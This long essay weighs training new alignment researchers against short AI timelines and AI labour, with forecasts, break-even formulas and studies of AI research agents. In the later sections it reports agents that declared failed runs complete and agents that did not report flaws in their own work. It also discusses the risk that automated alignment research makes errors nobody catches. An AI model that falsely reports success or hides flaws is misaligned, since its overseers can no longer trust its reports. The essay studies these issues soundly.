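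Suppose a team grows from 30 people to 90. Of the 60 recruits, 20 come from alignment non-profits, 15 come from fellowships, and 25 are engineers who were doing other work inside the company. The 20 were already doing alignment research, so the field gains nothing from their move unless they get more done with the company's models and computing power. Many of the 15 fellows would have found alignment jobs elsewhere. The 25 engineers are new to alignment. The field therefore gains between 25 and 40 people from the team's 60 recruits.

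The engineers are the best evidence that money can overcome the delay. They already know how the company's models work and have experienced colleagues nearby, so they can run useful experiments within months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that the people who built the company's most capable systems would need to spend more of their effort checking that those systems are safe. Such a shift wouldn't require hiring, and it would take people away from making AI more powerful rather than from other alignment groups. But this was a statement of intent on the day the company's shares began trading, and he gave no numbers.

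Tripling a team with beginners is hard because they need supervision. When a team triples in a year, two thirds of its members are new. If each newcomer needed three hours of guidance a week, each existing member would spend six hours a week supervising. They could manage that for a while, though some of them would have joined only a year earlier. The company can grow with less strain by hiring people who already work well alone, and it can afford to. Anthropic's residency for experienced people pays much more than MATS does.

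When a recruit comes from a non-profit, the company benefits from training that somebody else provided, and the non-profit has to train a junior replacement with one fewer mentor. This is close to the crowding out that Goolsbee described. The company's gain may still be larger than the non-profit's loss, because some safety work is possible only with access to the company's models.

This rate of growth can't continue for long. A team of 30 that tripled every year would have 2,430 members after four years, about four times McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025. Anthropic could show how much of its growth came from people new to alignment by publishing what its recruits were doing a year before they joined.

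## When training pays off if time is short

AI companies can avoid much of the training delay by hiring people trained elsewhere, but a newcomer still has to choose between training first and contributing now. Training that ends after transformative AI arrives may be wasted. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so the newcomer has to weigh the benefit of training against the chance of finishing too late. Premise 5, that the time left is not much longer than the training, depends on how large that chance is.

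### Where the forecasts stand

Some of the shortest published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave median dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

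The group changed its forecast because METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have shortened, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

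The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect to wait much longer. They were asked about a commercially available AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 2047.

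The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Its forecasts may also be too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The philosopher Toby Ord is between the two groups. He told Wiblin (2026) that his median for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He calls this "the deadline for alignment". This is the most useful of these definitions for someone planning their training, since people might still do valuable alignment research for some time after a company automates its own. Ord's 80% interval in *Broad Timelines* (2026) runs from three to 100 years.

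### How much better training has to make someone

*How should my timelines influence my career choice?* describes a master's student in Amsterdam who thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. The student could become an engineer almost immediately, or spend four or five years on a PhD and become a researcher.

Suppose the student would produce one unit of research a year as an engineer, *p* units a year during the PhD and *q* units a year afterwards. The PhD takes *L* years, and *s* is the chance that the deadline is more than *L* years away. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't yet come, the PhD pays off when

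*p*(1 − *s*) + *qs* > 1

The rule works because, under this assumption, someone who finishes training can expect as much time before the deadline as they could when they started. So a share *s* of their total expected working time falls after the PhD, and the rest falls during it. If the median deadline is *m* years away, *s* is 2^(−*L*/*m*).

The Amsterdam student has a 79% chance of finishing a five-year PhD in time. The PhD would pay off if it made them 1.26 times as productive as they would have been as an engineer, even if they produced nothing before graduating. The table gives the value that *q* must exceed for other deadlines. A one-year median is close to the latest AI Futures forecast, and 24 years matches the expert panel's 2050.

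| Median deadline | Chance of finishing a five-year PhD in time | PhD, no output during training | PhD, half output during training | Four-month fellowship, no output during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 32 | 16.5 | 1.26 |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 24 years | 87% | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

A fellowship needs to achieve very little to be worthwhile, even with a median of one year left. A PhD is easy to justify with a median of ten years, hard with three and almost impossible with one. In MATS's survey, the average mentor valued a productive hour about four times as highly as the average fellow did. If a PhD could turn the average fellow into the average mentor, it would be worthwhile with a median of three years but not with one.

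But *q* compares someone who has done a PhD with the same person after five years in a job, where they would also have improved. Some researchers believe people learn as much on a good engineering team as in a PhD. If so, *q* is close to 1, and the PhD doesn't pay off at any deadline unless the student produces at least as much during it as they would have in the job.

The median can also mislead people who are torn between very different forecasts. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a one-year median and a 24-year median. Their overall median is about three and a half years, for which the rule would require a *q* of 2.8. The correct figure is 1.3, even if they stop counting after a 40-year career, because nearly all their expected working years come from the case where AI arrives late, and in that case they will probably have time to use the PhD.

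### The case for ignoring timelines when choosing a PhD

Lawsen (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, while working as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. It starts by distinguishing a median from a predicted date. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its users gave only a 7% chance that it would arrive in 2027 and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived. Assuming it hadn't, someone who delayed their career by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a PhD that raised their impact by a factor of 2.2 would make up for the delay.

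Lawsen then argues that even this overstates the downside of doing a PhD. Forecasts of AGI are unreliable, so people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates than Metaculus did. PhD students also produce research, and some produce important research by their second year. People who skip the PhD follow a different path rather than getting the same career six years sooner. They also spend the first couple of years learning, and some jobs are closed to them. Lawsen expects the large differences between PhDs, and in how well a PhD suits each person, to matter more than the timeline.

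The argument has several caveats. A wider spread of probabilities may also make very early dates more likely. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from methods like today's, and academics have less access to the most advanced models than companies do. Students may not get to work on alignment at all, which matters more when time is short. Lawsen also thinks it is a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one could get the job without it.

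One critic accepted most of these points but not the conclusion. The critic argued that if forecasts have become shorter, fewer people should probably be doing PhDs, so a PhD should have to suit someone better than before to be worth it. Lawsen replied that they mainly disagreed about whether to plan careers by first deciding how many people the field needs in each role.

The critic's point has become stronger since 2023. With a three-year median, the chance of having more than six years is 25%, so a PhD has to quadruple someone's impact to break even if they produce nothing during it. With a one-year median, the chance is below 2%, and the PhD has to multiply their impact by 64. Personal fit can easily make someone two or three times more effective, but hardly 64 times. Lawsen's conclusion still holds for people who expect the deadline to be ten or more years away, or who give that possibility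 substantial weight.

### Kidd's advice to choose one future

Ryan Kidd offered newcomers a procedure for the same decision in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). He was worried about people who came to believe in short timelines and immediately dropped everything for research that might pay off soon, although they lacked the experience to contribute much to it. He suggested that they write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much good each plan would do. They should then multiply the probability of each date by the good its plan would do, and follow the plan with the highest result. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)

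This can favour planning for a less likely future, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 60% chance that AI comes early and a 40% chance that it comes late. Their best plan for the early date is to take a job now, which would do two units of good. Their best plan for the late date is a PhD, which would do six. The job scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the PhD scores 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so they should do the PhD.

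But the job would also do some good if AI came late. If it did four units of good in that case, its total expected value would be 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, compared with 2.4 for a PhD that achieved nothing by the early date. Kidd suggested that cautious people might prefer plans that are useful in more than one future. Such plans seem better for everyone else too, since the aim is to do the most good across all possible futures.

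The estimates in the calculation may also be biased. Newcomers who picture only research may underestimate what they could do in a short time through policy work or public outreach. Forecasts have mostly become shorter in the past several years, so a plan that only just favours the late date may stop doing so a year later. A newcomer who has never tried research can't know how much good they would do after a PhD, but they could find out through a fellowship or internship without a large commitment.

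Kidd's advice has another weakness. If many people take it and all conclude that they can do the most good in 2042, the field does less research now and is less prepared for an early deadline. Each person should therefore take account of what others are already doing.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked more generally when people should do different kinds of work. Research on a distant problem may turn out to address the wrong question, or someone may later do it more easily with better tools. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Education, however, is better done early, because people then have longer to use what they learn. It is also better to correct the field's direction early and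 to bring people in early, since they can bring in others.

Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, so a hundred people working for one year can't necessarily do what ten people could do in ten years. Ord was least certain about this point, since the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on building up the field, and do more of the research on specific risks after that. He relied on expert surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts now put human-level AI earlier than those surveys did, so by his own reasoning the balance should have moved towards research.

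Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to prepare for early AI even if it is unlikely. If AI comes late, many people will have decades to work on safety, whereas if it comes soon, only people already in the field can help. An extra year of work is usually worth more when fewer people have worked on the problem. He compared the value *v* of work aimed at early AI (*S*, for "soon") with work aimed at later AI (*L*):

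*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work people will do on the problem before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected a few estimates from colleagues at Oxford. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on early AI about three times as valuable.

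The answer depends heavily on the last number. Individual estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would make work on early AI anywhere from half to ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which extra work now attracts more work later, and there work on early AI was only about two thirds as valuable. He was reluctant to take either model at face value and thought the truth lay somewhere between them.

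His argument matters for the person who gives equal weight to one-year and 24-year medians. If a year of work is worth the same whether AI comes early or late, a PhD has to make them 1.3 times as productive to pay off. But if so few others would have time to help before an early deadline that all the work this person could do by then without a PhD is worth as much as all they could do before a late one, the PhD would have to make them 2.4 times as productive.

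### Mentors and funders

A mentor chooses between doing research now and training someone who will do more of it later. Suppose a mentor who produces one unit of research a year gives up a tenth of that output for six months to train a newcomer. The mentor's *p* is 0.9, and *q* is 1 plus the research the newcomer adds each year because of the training. Training pays off if the newcomer adds just over 1% of the mentor's output with a three-year median, or 4% with a one-year median. So even mentors who expect AI very soon should usually be willing to teach for a few months.

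Supervising a PhD student is riskier. If it takes 5% of the supervisor's output for five years, the graduate must add 11% of that output to make up for it with a median deadline of three years, and 155% with a median of one year. But if the student's papers during the PhD make up for the 5%, the supervisor loses nothing while waiting, so the deadline no longer matters. Mentors who expect AI soon should therefore prefer students who can contribute to their research early on.

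The case for training future mentors is that they will train others. Suppose the benefit of training them grows by 25% a year, Kidd's estimate of how fast the field is growing. If the median time to the deadline is three years, there is a 21% chance each year that the deadline arrives before anyone can use the benefit. Multiplying 1.25 by 0.79 gives 0.99, so the growth and the risk almost cancel out. With a ten-year median, the expected benefit rises by 17% a year, and with a one-year median it falls by 37%. The 25% is probably too high, since some of the field's growth comes from people who would have joined anyway.

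It makes sense for a funder to pay for both fellowships and PhDs, because the first few good places of either kind are worth more than the hundredth. If the one-year median is right, a fellowship has a 79% chance of finishing in time and a PhD has a 3% chance. If the 24-year median is right, the chances are 99% and 87%, but a funder who paid only for fellowships might have too few research leads.

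Ord told Wiblin that people should specialise, with some preparing for early AI and others for late AI. He rejects advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. His own books, for example, take about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so writing one keeps 80% of its expected value. TheZvi expects AI much sooner, but also thinks a plan is bad if it has no fallback in case AI arrives later.

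How quickly to spend is a separate decision. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled it for philanthropists and concluded that they should probably be spending more now. Such a model is most useful to someone who controls the field's whole budget. A funder with a small share also has to consider what other funders will pay for. If the others already fund hundreds of fellowships, adding a few PhD places may be better, even for a funder who thinks AI will probably come soon.

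### If the last year matters most

Research just before the deadline may be worth more than research today, since people will have a much better idea of what advanced AI looks like. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year, this doesn't strengthen the case for training now, because the break-even rule stays the same. Take the extreme case in which only research at the very end matters. Someone who doesn't train will be producing one unit a year when the deadline comes. Someone who trains will be producing *p* if it comes during training, which has probability 1 − *s*, and *q* if it comes afterwards, which has probability *s*. Training pays off if *p*(1 − *s*) + *qs* is more than 1, as before.

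The rule does change if research becomes more valuable with each calendar year, however far away the deadline is. With a three-year median, a PhD with no output during training would need a *q* of 2.1 instead of 3.2 if research were worth twice as much after five years. Research may instead become less valuable each year. One of Lawsen's critics estimated that field-building work is worth 10% to 20% more for each year earlier it happens. If the same were true of research, at a rate of 15%, a five-year delay would halve its value and double the required *q* to 6.4. Lawsen answered that a PhD replaces someone's most junior years, when their work is worth least.

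Training can also change what a person is good at. The Amsterdam student wondered whether engineers or researchers would be more valuable in the years just before human-level AI. An experienced engineer may be more useful than a recent PhD graduate if most of the work by then is applying known safety methods to new models. But the graduate may be more useful than several engineers if the hard part is deciding which methods to trust.

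People may also get some warning. A student who sees the deadline coming a year ahead can leave the PhD and spend that year on urgent research, whereas an engineer who learns there is more time than expected has to apply for a PhD and wait to start. Lawsen sees this as a reason to start a PhD, but admits that the warning could be the arrival of AGI itself.

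## How AI tools change training and the demand for new researchers

By the time someone finishes training, AI may already do the work they trained for, even if transformative AI has not yet arrived. AI tools could also help people learn faster, which would weaken premise 2 because producing an independent researcher would no longer take years. If the tools make trained researchers more productive, the field will need fewer of them for the same amount of research. If AI does newcomers' work, funders can buy research without waiting for anyone to train, which would defeat premise 4, but newcomers may lose the work they learn from.

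### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All the developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

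The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them. The effect also depended on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
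| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 developers who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%. They learned as much as they would have without the assistant, but took about as long as the developers without AI. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools, which can do a whole task with little human involvement, to harm learning more.

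Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised later scores, measured without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later work, mainly for people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

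These experiments tested coding, writing and similar tasks, not research taste. AI could still help people develop taste faster by shortening the projects that Gleave thinks they learn from. If AI cut the coding in a six-month project from three months to two weeks, ten projects would take just under three years instead of five. But newcomers learn from a failed project only if they understand why it failed, and someone who let AI write the code may not know whether the problem was in the idea or the code.

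### Who gets more done with AI

Senior engineers gain much more from AI tools than juniors do, according to the employers MATS interviewed at the end of 2025. Experienced engineers notice when AI has designed code badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

Earlier research found the opposite. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and software companies in which less experienced workers gained most. In one, an AI tool that suggested code raised developers' output by 26%. But that study used measures such as the number of code changes submitted, which would include bad code that someone later had to replace. The tools have also changed, and AI now builds entire features for some of the teams MATS spoke to, so a developer has to judge a whole design instead of a few suggested lines. Both findings could be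 right, though MATS did not measure anyone's output.

Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected research taste, strategic judgement, skill in working with people and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. Teichman added that AI companies increasingly look for iterators with exceptional taste, or for people who can also come up with new research agendas.

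This would change who finds it easiest to enter the field. According to the notes for the Cognitive Revolution episode with Kidd, coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. That should help mathematicians who have good ideas but little programming experience, and it may weaken the prospects of good programmers who need someone else to supply the ideas.

### Can AI do a newcomer's research?

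*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI tools can do some alignment research. AI agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, complying with disguised harmful requests and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with it and tested the model on three to five benchmarks. They then shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

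Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

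For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, at $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

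Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The researchers had one try and couldn't see how their ideas performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, so it was partly due to luck. The scoring probably widened the gap, since an idea that worked on two benchmarks but failed on the third got no credit, and its author couldn't fix it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

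Another of their results is harder to explain away. They ran the agents 30 times starting from an idea by a researcher with a couple of years in the field, and 30 times without one. On these problems, the researchers' ideas made no measurable difference to how well the agents did.

But someone had already turned each of these problems into a score. The title of Anthropic's August announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits the important qualification "well-characterized". In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to take over alignment experiments first. He points out that designing the benchmarks is often the hardest part of such research, and groups it with the conceptual work that he thinks will be harder to automate.

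Agents did much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of AI usage to answer each question and write a paper. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of two and one out of six.

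The agents lacked research taste. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, badly designed tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. A newcomer who relied on AI in place of a mentor might have the same difficulty, because the most important criticisms would be mixed in with many minor ones.

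Two papers are a small sample. The authors who graded them knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way.

Later tests include stronger models. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) gave 15 open research problems to nine agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Almost none of the 135 submissions met every requirement. When the threshold was lowered to 90% of the requirements in each category, three agents succeeded on 87%, 60% and 60% of the problems, and the other six succeeded on none. The best agents are therefore close to producing acceptable research, but someone has to find its flaws, and the agents do not reliably report them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of 849 failed runs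 by ten models, in which 641 ended with a message that the work was complete.

### The case for buying AI labour instead

Some people will conclude from results like Chen's that training juniors is no longer worthwhile. That is true only if AI will be able to do independent research sooner than someone who starts training today. It must also be possible to buy AI labour without using much of senior researchers' time, and to trust the results or have other AI systems check them.

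Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than directly aligning an AI smarter than people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that AI labour might do decades of technical work in a short period, which would make even very slow research agendas worth developing now.

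If AI companies soon build agents that can run experiments, even a six-month fellowship that teaches this skill is a bad investment, because by the time it ends, its graduates may be competing with agents that cost $4 an hour.

Funders can't yet buy AI labour with money alone, though. In an earlier example, a mentor spent three hours a week on a newcomer and got back the equivalent of eight hours of the mentor's own work. Suppose the mentor could spend the same three hours directing AI agents and get back 12. A mentor who cared only about their own research would choose the agents, and the newcomer would have to find supervision elsewhere. The field would get more research this year but might lose a future mentor. The shortage of senior researchers would also remain, because every 12 hours of research would still require three hours of the mentor's time. Premise 4 fails only if that supervision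 time becomes very small.

### The case that judgement becomes scarce

People who think supervision will remain necessary conclude the opposite. They expect AI to produce research faster than experienced people can check it, so people who can tell good research from bad will become the scarcest input. AI agents, rather than newcomers, would take up mentors' time. This argument assumes that AI cannot check its own research well enough, and that people need research experience to check it.

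*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to accept the first assumption. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI agents could therefore make systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. A company might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Buying more AI labour would produce more evidence with the same errors.

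*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI will produce more research than people can review long before it produces any they can't understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that, if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

How much this limits research depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, with 80 spent running experiments and 20 spent choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI runs the experiments but the researcher needs 20 hours to check them, each project takes 40 hours of human time. The researcher can then do 2.5 times as many projects, and faster AI wouldn't raise that number. Cutting the checking to five hours would raise it to four. If AI could also choose the questions and interpret the results,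 there would be almost no limit, and the people who want to buy AI labour would be right.

Mentors in open-source software already spend more time checking newcomers' work because of AI. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, studied Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced programmers. They interviewed 15 mentors and administrators and read discussions among mentors from 25 organisations. AI helped with onboarding and first reviews of code, but it made applications and finished work a much weaker guide to what newcomers could do. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant didn't know how to use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors to explain a change they had made and got an answer written by AI. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer handle the work.

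Alignment fellowships with thousands of applicants probably have a similar problem. Xing, Feng and colleagues found that banning AI-written code leaves mentors trying to work out who wrote what, which they considered close to impossible. Requiring newcomers to explain their work is easier to enforce and lets mentors teach while they check, but it still takes mentors' time.

There is less evidence for the assumption that good judges need research experience. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result supports it somewhat, because people who had let AI handle the errors were worse at finding errors afterwards. If the same is true of research, employers who stop hiring juniors will later have fewer people able to check AI's work. In the earlier model of mentor growth, with three years of training, growth would fall from about 10% a year to about 4% if employers hired fewer juniors and only 5% of trainees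 became mentors instead of 10%. Employers would see no difference in the number of new mentors for the first three years, because those people would already be in training.

The evidence so far suggests that AI can replace some supervised contributors on problems that someone has already turned into a benchmark. It gives much less reason to stop training people who could become independent researchers, since agents still fail at the choices those people would make. Replacement is a bigger concern for fellowships that mainly teach people to run experiments than for those that make fellows choose a question, defend it and decide when to give up on it.

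### An experiment that would separate them

The two sides disagree about whether experienced people improve the research that AI agents do, and whether newcomers could do the same job. Researchers could test this by giving agents alignment questions that have no benchmark. The agents would work alone on some attempts, under a newcomer on others and under an experienced researcher on the rest, with the same budget each time. Other experts would judge the results without knowing who, if anyone, had directed the agents.

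If the agents did as well alone as under an experienced researcher, training juniors would be hard to justify. If experienced researchers got clearly better results than newcomers, judgement would be scarce and training would still be worthwhile. If newcomers did as well as experienced researchers, and both did better than the agents alone, the field would still need people but wouldn't need to train them for years.

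Chen and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they compared agents with and without a researcher's idea, but only on problems with benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues used questions without benchmarks but didn't put a person in charge. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts, and *rTaste* (2026) tests AI systems' judgement in the early stages of research. Good results on such tests would favour buying AI labour, but an AI can judge proposals well and still fail to abandon its own when it should, as Kirgis's agents did.

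The judges would need days for each result, or they might miss the kind of error that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The organisers could also hide known mistakes in the data or code and count how many each group found. They would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the advantage of experienced researchers shrank each time, funders could estimate when it would disappear and compare that date with when a new trainee would be ready.
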